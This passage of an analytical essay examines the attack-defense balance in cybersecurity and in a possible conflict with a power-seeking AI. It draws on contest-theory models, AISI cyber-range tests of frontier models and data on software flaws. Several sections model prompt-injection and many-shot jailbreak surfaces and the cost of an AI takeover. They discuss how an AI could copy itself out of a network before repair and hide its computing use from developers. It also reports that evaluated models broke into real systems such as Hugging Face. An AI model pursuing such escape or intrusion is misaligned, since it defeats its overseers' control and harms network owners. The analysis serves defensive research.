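- With less investment, they leave gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any.

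The second condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires the attack surface to be finite and defenders to cover points on it faster than new ones appear. Software companies add flaws whenever they add features. Suppose a company's updates introduce ten new flaws a month, and its engineers repair half of all existing flaws at the end of each month. The number of flaws settles at 20 just before each round of repairs and 10 just after. Even if the engineers repaired every flaw each month, ten would accumulate before the next round. To reduce the exposure further, the company would have to repair flaws more often or introduce fewer.

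For growing investment to favour the defenders, they must also be able to repair the flaws they find. Engineers can permanently remove a flaw in a program by patching it. But a factory may depend on an old controller that nobody can update, and no patch can fix an employee who is open to bribery. The defenders can only watch such weak points, and each one takes up attention for as long as it exists. If they can watch five of ten weak points, the price of an unwatched one stays at 2 even after they have found all ten. Better search tools then favour the attacker, because it can use every weakness it finds, while the defenders only learn of more places to watch.

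*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant in practice only if companies actually invest in cyberdefense. If the attacker's effort grows while a mining company never updates its software, the attacker gains.

Some defenders enlarge their own attack surface by adopting AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose best defense spending per unit of AI deployed is √(loss from a breach × capability of the AI) − 1. If the product of loss and capability rises from 4 to 9, the firm should double its spending per unit from 1 to 2. If the product is 1 or less, it should spend nothing. A company that deploys stronger AI to protect itself may therefore need some of the added strength to protect the AI.

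### A surface without an end

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies the defense of AI systems, such as an assistant that reads documents and uses software for a person. An attack can be a piece of text, such as an instruction hidden in a document. Blocking one wording may leave every paraphrase effective.

If the number of possible attacks, N, is finite, the defenders eventually block them all under three assumptions. These are that the defenders have at least some minimum chance, ε, of finding each remaining attack in every round of testing, that every discovery leads to a working repair, and that later updates never undo a repair. The chance that any attack remains after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a 5 percent chance of finding each one per round, the defenders can be 99 percent sure of having blocked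 them all after 225 rounds. With a million attacks they need only 360 rounds, but keeping the chance at 5 percent for each attack would probably take far more testing per round.

Repairs help the defender much more when each one blocks a whole family of attacks. If testers try one attack at a time at random, they need about 7,500 tries on average to find all of 1,000 attacks. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100, and finding one attack is enough to block its whole family, they need about 29 tries on average to block them all.

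But a model that accepts longer inputs is open to attacks that didn't fit into shorter ones. One known technique fills a long prompt with examples of forbidden behavior until the model imitates them. If the attack surface keeps growing in this way, the defenders can eventually block any particular attack but will never have blocked them all. Suppose they block attack number 1 in the first round, number 2 in the second, and so on without end. Each attack eventually stops working, but after every round at least one still works, which is all a patient attacker needs.

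The assumption that repairs last is also doubtful for AI systems. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can disrupt a model's earlier safety training. They also note that defenders who learn of an attack from a real incident can prevent a repeat but not the original harm. If that harm were a successful takeover, there might be nobody able to make the repair.

### How much defense deters a search?

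If defenders can make it unprofitable to search for flaws, they don't have to block every attack. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. The defenders first choose how fast they find flaws, f, and how fast they repair a system after a break-in, r. The attacker then chooses its search effort, A, at a cost of c per unit. In the simplest version, the attacker finds the flaw before the defenders do with probability A/(A + f), which is the ratio form with a decisiveness of 1. A break-in earns the attacker v per unit of time until the system is repaired, or v/r on average.

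As in the zinc contest, a side stops competing when its opponent's effort is large enough relative to the prize. The attacker gives up when

f × r ≥ v/c

The next table uses their illustrative values of v = 4 and c = 1, so deterrence requires a product of 4.

| Speed of finding flaws (f) | Speed of repair (r) | Attacker's effort | Chance of a break-in | Average time under the attacker's control |
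|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the defenders' search speed or their repair speed lowers the chance of a break-in equally, but doubling repair speed also halves the time that a successful attacker stays in. The cheapest way to deter an attack is usually to improve both. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, deterrence costs 2.58 if the defenders can invest in both speeds and 3.40 if they can invest only in search speed.

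Full deterrence may cost defenders more than it saves them. Suppose the attacker becomes a hundred times as productive, so the product f × r must be a hundred times as large to deter it. Defenders could achieve this by becoming ten times as fast at both search and repair, so their required effort grows more slowly than the attacker's ability. But unless repair is very cheap, the most they should be willing to pay for each unit of search speed falls a hundredfold, because each unit now does much less to discourage the attacker. If search speed costs more than that, they do better to buy some protection and accept that attacks will continue. Full deterrence would become worthwhile again only if their potential losses also rose a hundredfold. A threat to a whole society could raise the losses that much, but a single company would count only its own share.

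More defense can also provoke more attack. In the model, an attacker that is still active may at first search harder to stay competitive when the defenders speed up. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives another reason. In its model, attackers use AI to make existing defenses less effective. The more defense there is, the more each unit of the attacker's AI achieves, although each additional unit achieves less than the one before. Both budgets might then rise together for years without either side becoming discouraged.

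In Majumdar and Chavan's paper, the attacker loses its income when the defenders repair the system. That describes a criminal who rents out access to hacked computers, but it is a poor description of an AI that needs only a few minutes inside a network to copy itself elsewhere, because repairing the network afterwards wouldn't undo the escape.

### Does the balance change much in practice?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology shifts the balance much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't overwhelmed the internet, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberspace. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of the world's population, show almost no long-run trend between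 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to airstrikes. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes them easier to attack.

Defenders also adapt. If thieves learn to open every lock on a zinc warehouse, the owner can hire guards, move the zinc or store less of it. A new weapon can therefore cost the defender no more than the cheapest adequate response, and forecasts that hold the defence constant will exaggerate the damage. This assumes that an adequate response exists and that defenders have time to adopt it.

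Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's post, objected that war deaths are a poor measure of the offence-defence balance, because many things affect how often governments fight. Stewart also pointed to technologies that did seem to shift the balance, such as cannons, which ended the advantage of castles. Another reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, suggests looking at territory instead. Four states now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while 100,000 years ago the four most powerful groups must have controlled far less than 1 percent.

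The same reply makes two points that matter more for an AI. The first is that a takeover needs only one period in which attack is much easier than defence, provided that period lasts long enough to make the result permanent. A conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later becomes vulnerable. The second is that an AI may not have to defend itself against its own weapons. If it no longer needed human labour, it could make the air unbreathable without much danger to itself. It could also keep its inventions secret or build weapons that people can't operate.

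These points weaken Tabarrok's explanation but don't disprove the pattern it explains. States copy each other's weapons, and an AI that attacked with ordinary hacking tools would have to expect other AI systems to use the same tools against it. The explanation fails for weapons that harm only living things and for attackers that don't care whether they survive. Wei Dai, another commenter, gave the example of a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered virus and so has nothing to defend.

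### Why an even balance is the most expensive

A shift towards offense would make attacks more likely to succeed, but it could also reduce spending on arms and shorten the fighting. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two equal states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When defense has a large advantage, a low level of arms is enough to keep the peace. As offense improves, each state must spend more to deter the other, until deterrence fails and war becomes the only outcome. If offense improves further, the states arm less and their wars become shorter. They are worst off at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where they spend heavily on arms and fight long wars.

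Extra weapons matter most when neither attack nor defense has a built-in edge, because they change little if one of them is almost sure to win anyway. Skaperdas and Vaidya's formula with a built-in advantage illustrates this. If the prize is worth $100 million to each side, decisiveness is 1, and ψ is the attacker's chance of winning at equal spending, then each side spends 100 × ψ × (1 − ψ) million dollars in equilibrium.

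| Attacker's chance at equal spending (ψ) | Each side's spending | Attacker's expected gain | Defenders' expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1 | 81 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 1 |

The attacker spends most when technology favors neither side. If technology moved from favoring defense to an even balance, the attacker's costs would rise from 9 million to 25 million while attack became more attractive. Neither high nor low costs of aggression therefore prove that defenders are safe.

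Bressler and colleagues connect their result with the unification of Japan and China. Japanese warlords fought for more than a century because none could hold large territories, until new weapons and better organization allowed three successive leaders to unite the country by about 1600. In ancient China, improved siege technology helped the state of Qin conquer all its rivals in nine years. Peace and prosperity followed in Japan, which is a gain in the model because a sole victor no longer needs to arm against anyone. But a defeated state gets nothing in the model. Two equal states might accept that gamble in advance, but people have no comparable reason to welcome a quick and decisive war if the likely victor is an AI with goals unlike their own.

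Whatever the balance between offense and defense, neither state attacks if a war would do so much damage that even certain victory would be worse than peace. Bressler and colleagues give nuclear weapons as an example, as long as each side could still retaliate after being hit. They also warn that leaders have often overestimated offense. Japan expected a swift victory in Korea in 1592, as Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980, but all three ended up in long wars of attrition.

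### Drones and pathogens

Missile defence shows what happens when the defender can't reach saturation. In a standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, and each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target. Suppose that chance is 80 percent and every missile that gets past hits the ship. With one interceptor per missile, an attack with 5 missiles scores one hit on average and an attack with 50 scores ten. To hold the average at one hit, the ship needs 5 interceptors against 5 missiles, 50 against 25, and 375 against 125, so the number of interceptors must grow faster than the number of missiles. A wall of interceptors around the ship would solve this problem, but the interceptors would collide and endanger friendly forces.

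Drones might escape this limit. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. Until defenders had that many drones, growth in swarms on both sides would help the attacker. Defenders could probably fill the airspace around a single power station long before they could protect every power line in a country, so an AI that struggled to destroy the station might still cut it off easily.

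Pathogens fit the conditions poorly, though Garfinkel and Dafoe leave them for future work. A vaccine protects against only one disease or a few related ones, and people can fall ill before it is ready. If attackers could design new viruses cheaply, defenders might need hundreds of vaccines. Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light look more promising because they work against many pathogens, like a repair that blocks a whole family of attacks. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology and thinks better technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence.

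States also hold back from using contagious weapons because the disease could spread to their own people. The Course Correct describes a hypothetical country whose impenetrable wall against invaders makes it safe for a neighbor to release a pathogen inside. An AI wouldn't need a wall to be safe from infection, so it would have reason to hold back only while it relied on human workers.

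## What do cyber tests and attacks with current AI systems show?

Much of the evidence so far comes from formulas, laboratory games and past wars. Hacking allows a more direct test, because researchers can have the same AI attack the same network a dozen times and add up what each break-in cost. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs such tests on simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. The models must break in and take control without human help.

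### A hardened network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections: the company runs its corporate, management and research systems separately, its administrators work from a dedicated computer, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), Zero Energy had none.

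Each model got a single objective, to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI tried three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which would have less than a one in twenty chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78 percent. This doesn't prove that the model always succeeds.

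Against the same defense, breaking in with the newer Astra model cost 39 percent as much as with the older one. The attacker's advantage per dollar, e in the earlier formulas, therefore rose about 2.5-fold from one version to the next.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. However, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, because Zero Energy lacked some protections that a fully hardened network would have. AISI had switched off a group of Windows security features that worked badly in the simulation, and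 the machines' software was last patched before September 2026.

### What did hardening add to the price?

The Last Ones, an older AISI range, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 in the same round of AISI testing. The models could use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and The Decoder reports that success was still rising with the number of tokens.

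GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy and used a median of 73 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview used about 330 million tokens per success on The Last Ones, a much easier network, if each of its first ten attempts used the full 100 million. This comparison is rough because tokens from different models don't cost the same, but it suggests that the models improved by more than enough between April and November to offset the extra hardening.

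The results don't show how much difference the hardening itself made, because both the network and the models changed. AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The best evidence that the hardening increased the resources needed for at least one model is that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. AISI notes that this model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failures don't show that it could never succeed.

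Hardening could stop one model but barely slow its successor. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the model gets all 32 steps right, and hardening raises the number of steps to 64.

| Reliability per step | Chance of success, 32 steps | Chance of success, 64 steps | Attempts per success, 32 steps | Attempts per success, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 27% | 7% | 3.7 | 14 |
| 98% | 52% | 27% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
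| 99.9% | 97% | 94% | 1.03 | 1.07 |

With the longer chain, the least reliable attacker needs almost four times as many attempts, but the most reliable one needs only about 3 percent more. These numbers don't describe AISI's ranges, because real models can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But Irregular's results fit the general pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent on Irregular's separate network attack tasks and 85 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on both. The gaps on these short tasks were modest, but on Zero Energy Sol failed completely and Astra succeeded completely. The resistance claim can therefore hold for a weak attacker and nearly fail for a strong one on the same network.

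### Nobody was on guard

All of Zero Energy's defenses were in place before the attack began. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. The test therefore measures how hard it is to beat a fixed defense and provides no evidence for or against the reaction claim.

A configuration mistake also gave the models a better start than AISI intended by letting them reach internal systems from the outset. They began much as an intruder with a foothold would, though without login credentials. AISI plans to test the intended and actual starting points separately in the next version. Other differences from a real company could have made the test easier or harder. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling",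 partly because a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

An active defender would probably lower the success rate. Alias Robotics, which sells automated defenses and so has an interest in the results, reports in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that attackers succeeded between 0 and 55 percent of the time when its software changed a network's settings during the attack. If an active defender cut GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate to 55 percent, each success would cost about $305 instead of $168. If the defender stopped nineteen attempts out of twenty, each success would cost about $3,400. Both amounts are tiny compared with the value of most company networks. An active defender would matter mainly because each failed attempt could expose the attacker.

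In Irregular's evaluation, the newer GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but almost the same at evading detection, scoring 52 percent to Sol's 51 percent. That is somewhat encouraging for defenders, but real security teams often miss intruders. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that human testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gained extensive control of networks at two infrastructure operators. Only one operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

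### Giving defenders the better model first

AI can also make defense easier. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of about 177,000 software flaws to examine what difference the project made.

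Mosk compared 13 firms with access, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with two other groups. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. The other was 26 large firms from outside China, but only until the end of May, because some may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the project in June. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. This removes differences that existed from the start and the effects of events that affected both groups equally, but it assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the project. Two checks support this assumption. The groups did not diverge noticeably in the months before the firms got the model, and the analysis showed no effect when it was repeated with a false launch date a year earlier.

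Before the launch, each Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month. After it, disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more flaws a month per firm. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws that the firms' own teams had found rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, which is strong evidence that the model helped them find new flaws.

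The rise was only about 40 percent relative to the large firms from outside China, and it was statistically weaker. The shorter period explains part of the gap, since the biggest increases came from June onwards. The Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison because they are smaller, disclose flaws under stricter national rules and had weaker AI tools. Mosk's estimates therefore measure the advantage of Mythos Preview over the tools the other firms had, and provide little evidence about the effect of AI compared with no AI.

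### Why attackers used a smaller share of the flaws

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

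The share fell because the total grew. For example, using Mosk's averages, 13 firms that each disclose 29 flaws a month disclose 377 together, and 6.5 of those is 1.7 percent. If each firm discloses 36 more, the total is 845 and the same 6.5 is only 0.8 percent, less than half the earlier share, even though no attacks have been prevented.

Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive. The fall within one month is statistically significant only against the Chinese firms, and the fall within three months only against the others. Exploitation is also so rare that the study could have missed a moderate rise or fall in the count, though not a doubling.

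Defenders may still have pre-empted later attacks. If so, the Glasswing firms should eventually have fewer zero days that attackers exploit before the flaws become public. The number is about four a month and hasn't fallen. Mosk points out that attackers had probably developed most of these exploits before the launch, so half a year may be too short to see a change.

There is also no sign that the firms are running out of flaws to find, which would happen near saturation. By June, their disclosures were more than four times the 2025 average.

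The study also covers a period when defenders had a better tool, Mythos Preview, that wasn't available to attackers. Other models were soon close behind. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched in late April, finished The Last Ones in 2 of its first 10 attempts, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. Mosk accepts that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on the two sides' relative capabilities.

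### How fast do attackers exploit flaws, and how fast do defenders repair them?

Mosk's data for flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 show how little time defenders had even before the launch:

| Whose software | Exploited within 90 days | Exploited flaws already in use when published | Median days from publication to first evidence of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 1.8% | 57% | 0 |
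| 26 large firms outside China | 1.1% | 44% | 6 |
| Chinese firms | 0.6% | 25% | 175 |
| All others | 1.0% | 41% | 17 |

The dates record when someone publicly reported an attack, so the attacks may have begun earlier. Attackers were already using more than half of the exploited flaws in the Glasswing firms' software on the day the flaws were published. Only earlier discovery could have prevented the first attacks through those flaws, because even faster patching after disclosure would have come too late. It is still unknown whether AI has shortened these times, because since the launch attackers have first exploited only five of the firms' flaws in the three months after disclosure, too few for an estimate.

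Repairs kept up with the extra disclosures. Mosk checked this using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms fixed only 28 percent of these flaws within 90 days of the report. They did not slow down afterwards, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The groups that distribute the Linux operating system still took a median of one day to pass on a fix.

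These figures cover only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, most of them still undisclosed, whereas the 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, the firms would need nearly two years to disclose 10,000 flaws, though other partners share the work. Defenders may therefore already be finding flaws faster than they can fix them.

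A fix also protects only the users who install it, and Mosk has no data on when they do. A study that Mosk cites found that a new flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detects an attack that uses it. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours to get through all of Zero Energy.

### Will attackers or defenders make better use of AI?

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He argues that an attacking program gets clear feedback, because an intrusion either works or doesn't, and that automated systems do well with such feedback. A defending program often doesn't get it. It also works on live systems, where a bad patch or rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a human has to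 approve each action and answer for it. Chismon writes that a botched defense looks much like an attack to some board members.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe takes the opposite view in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders own the software and can check it with AI before release, and that they outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. He also thinks defenders have more to gain, because skilled attackers can already get into any organization they choose, while defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

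Saxe's point about computing power seems the weakest of these. At $168 per break-in, attackers don't need much computing power, and extra processors don't help defenders who are waiting for someone to approve a patch. The claim that skilled attackers can already get in anywhere is plausible, and the American red-team exercise fits it. But skilled teams are scarce, so if a model can do similar work for a few hundred dollars, serious attacks could become much more common even if the best attacks got no better.

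Defenders gain a stronger advantage from owning the software. Glasswing firms found many more flaws and repaired the ones they disclosed as fast as before, as Saxe would predict. However, the backlog of undisclosed flaws supports Chismon. Defenders can avoid some of the danger Chismon describes by working on a copy of the software. AISI had a range of models look for mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems in two weeks. A hospital or factory with decades-old equipment may not have a copy to work on.

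Martin reports that by September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Epoch AI mentions a similar argument from skeptics, who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. These observations are evidence against the most alarming short-term forecasts, but attackers may be slow to adopt new tools, and both observations predate the Zero Energy results. After those results came out, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI had changed the risks for all organizations. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* expects AI-enabled attacks to become far more common within months and says the time left to prepare is limited.

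### An AI acting on its own behalf

The computing cost of breaking into a network would rarely be an obstacle for a power-seeking AI with abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's. If a thousand networks were as vulnerable as Zero Energy and nobody reacted, the AI could break into all of them for about $168,000, and the last would cost no more than the first. Hardening that made each break-in ten times as expensive would hardly deter an AI that stood to gain millions. To protect the networks, hardening would have to make success very unlikely, as it did against GPT-5.6 Sol.

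The Glasswing results are also less reassuring about this kind of attacker than about human criminals. Relative to the large firms outside China, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code (working demonstrations of how to use a flaw) rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did, but the number that attackers used stayed the same. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the highest expected return. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself would have more capacity, so it might use many of the flaws that criminals now ignore.

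But the $168 leaves out most of what an AI would need if it acted against its developers' wishes. In AISI's test, people supplied the computing power and the goal, and they switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. An AI acting alone would have to get computing power without alerting its developers, who could shut it down. A run also ended once the model controlled the research systems, so the test didn't measure the cost of keeping that control or of turning it into money, factories or political power. Those costs correspond to the cost of garrisons in the earlier model of conquest, and they could be much larger than the cost of getting in.

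In the summer of 2026, according to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. After an OpenAI model exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities. These incidents confirm that the models' cyber abilities work outside simulations, but the models in Martin's account were taking security tests, so their break-ins are weak evidence about what an AI would do in pursuit of its own goal.

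## Do separate defenders unite against a common threat?

The contest models so far have mostly treated the defenders as a single party with a single budget. In practice they would be separate states, companies and AI systems. If some of them defeated a power-seeking AI, the others would be safe too, even those that had done nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because nobody can keep it from those who didn't contribute, and one person benefiting from it leaves no less for others. Each defender is therefore tempted to leave the fighting to the rest.

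### Who pays when everyone benefits?

Suppose three firms depend on the zinc. Keeping it from the AI is worth $100 million to the first firm, $60 million to the second and $40 million to the third, and the AI values it at $100 million. The firms' efforts add together, each unit of effort costs any firm or the AI $1 million, and decisiveness is 1. The economist Kyung Hwan Baik solved contests of this form. Sheremeta (2011) explains in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* that only the group member that values victory most contributes anything.

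With these illustrative numbers, the first firm and the AI each spend $25 million, and each has an even chance of ending up with the zinc. Another $1 million spent on defense would then raise the chance of keeping the zinc by one percentage point. That increase is worth $1 million to the first firm, just enough to justify the last million it spent. It is worth only $600,000 to the second firm and $400,000 to the third, so they spend nothing.

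If the firms acted as one, with a joint stake of $200 million, they would spend $44 million. The AI's chance of winning would fall to one third, and its expected gain would fall from $25 million to $11 million. Without such an agreement, adding ten more firms with stakes of $90 million each wouldn't change the AI's costs. Adding a firm with a stake of $150 million would make a difference, but the first firm would then stop paying and leave the new one to fund the defense alone.

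The other firms still matter because they can contribute if the first firm runs short of money. If the first firm could raise only $10 million, the second would add about $4 million, and the AI would win 63 percent of the time instead of 68 percent.

People in experiments free-ride much less than theory predicts. Sheremeta put 108 students into groups of three, in which one member stood to win 60 tokens and the other two 30 each. In theory, the member with the most at stake should have spent 15 tokens and the others nothing. The groups spent 40.5 on average, and the members with less at stake contributed about 70 percent of the time. In another version, a group with stakes of 90, 15 and 15 faced one with stakes of 60, 30 and 30. The first group should have won 60 percent of the time because it had the member with the most at stake, but the second won 59 percent of the time. Sheremeta thinks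 the most likely explanation is that people identified with their group. Some of the extra spending may just be the overspending seen in other contest experiments.

### When extra defenders add strength

In Baik's model, a member's last hour of work is no harder than the first. This is unrealistic for people giving up their own time, since someone who already spends ten hours a day on the defense will find an eleventh much harder than a newcomer finds the first. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, showed that the result can reverse when each additional hour is harder than the last.

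They were answering the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued in 1965 that large groups pursue their common interests less effectively than small ones. In their model, whether the larger group has the advantage depends on how steeply the cost of one more unit of effort rises as a member does more. If the benefit is a pure public good, any rise makes the larger group more likely to win. If the members have to divide a fixed prize, the larger group is still more likely to win when each member's total cost rises more steeply than the square of their effort. The group's total effort increases as it grows, even though each member does less.

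As an illustration, suppose every defender values victory at 100, the attacker does too, and an effort of a costs anyone a²/2.

| Number of defenders | Effort by each | Combined effort | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 28.7 | 9% |

This gives the attacker the same rising costs as a single person. An AI that could run more copies of itself might instead face a constant cost per unit of effort. If that cost were 1, the AI would win 80 percent of the time against one defender, 70 percent against four and 32 percent against a hundred. More defenders would still lower its chances, but it would take many of them to bring those chances below 50 percent.

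Small obstacles to joining in can undo the effect. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, found that when taking part carries a small fixed burden, such as the time needed to learn what to do, large groups fail to provide the good if it is sufficiently rival, meaning that one member's use leaves less for the others. This is a bigger problem for people defending a stock of zinc they will have to share than for people defending their freedom. In the experiments in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 people provided a public good even though each person's contribution hardly mattered, which also counts against Olson's pessimism.

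### How alliances share the burden

Allied states can differ enormously in how much they have at stake. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) predicted in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that the larger members would pay more than their share. In their simplest example, Big Atlantis would buy more defense on its own than Little Atlantis would. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis's army is already larger than the one Little Atlantis wanted, so Little Atlantis disbands its own. The alliance also buys too little defense, because each country ignores the benefit to its allies.

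They tested this on the 14 members of NATO with armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defense, Germany 5.5 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. By their figures, the United States had 60 percent of the alliance's combined product and accounted for 71 percent of its military spending. The correlation between a country's rank in economic size and its rank in the share of product spent on defense was 0.49, which was statistically significant. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share spent on defense, but it was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, which did not concern its allies.

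Later research supports only part of the theory. *Free-riding in alliances* found that the vast majority of NATO's smaller members free-rode between 1956 and 1988, but that the smallest did not free-ride more than the others. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's economy free-ride. Allies bargain, and a large ally may demand more from the small ones than the theory assumes.

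The gap in defense spending within NATO is still wide. The United States spent $2,244 per person in 2024, while the European members spent $593 on average, according to *Defence burden sharing in Europe* by HCSS, a Dutch research institute.

Countries seem to free-ride less as danger grows. Olson and Zeckhauser expected this in all-out war, when a country may want so much more security that it keeps up its own effort even as its allies increase theirs. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilized. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that many European NATO members raised their defense spending or promised to do so after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If an AI attacked openly, countries would probably free-ride much less than they do in peacetime. But they would have to build up most of their defense against an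 AI before any open attack, when they are most tempted to leave the cost to others.

### The weakest member and the best one

Adding up contributions makes sense for soldiers or money, but other kinds of defense depend on a single member. If several companies share a network, the AI can get in through the one with the worst security. Economists call this a weakest-link case, because the weakest effort decides the outcome. In a best-shot case, the best effort protects everyone, as when one company finds a flaw in software they all use and publishes a fix.

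The table shows the AI's chance of success against the three firms under each rule, assuming the firm with the most at stake provides the best effort. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Stakes of the defending firms ($ million) | Efforts add up, or the best one protects all | The weakest effort decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 60, 40 | 50% | 71% |
| 100, 60, 40 and a new firm with 150 | 40% | 71% |
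| 100, 60, 40 and a new firm with 10 | 50% | 91% |

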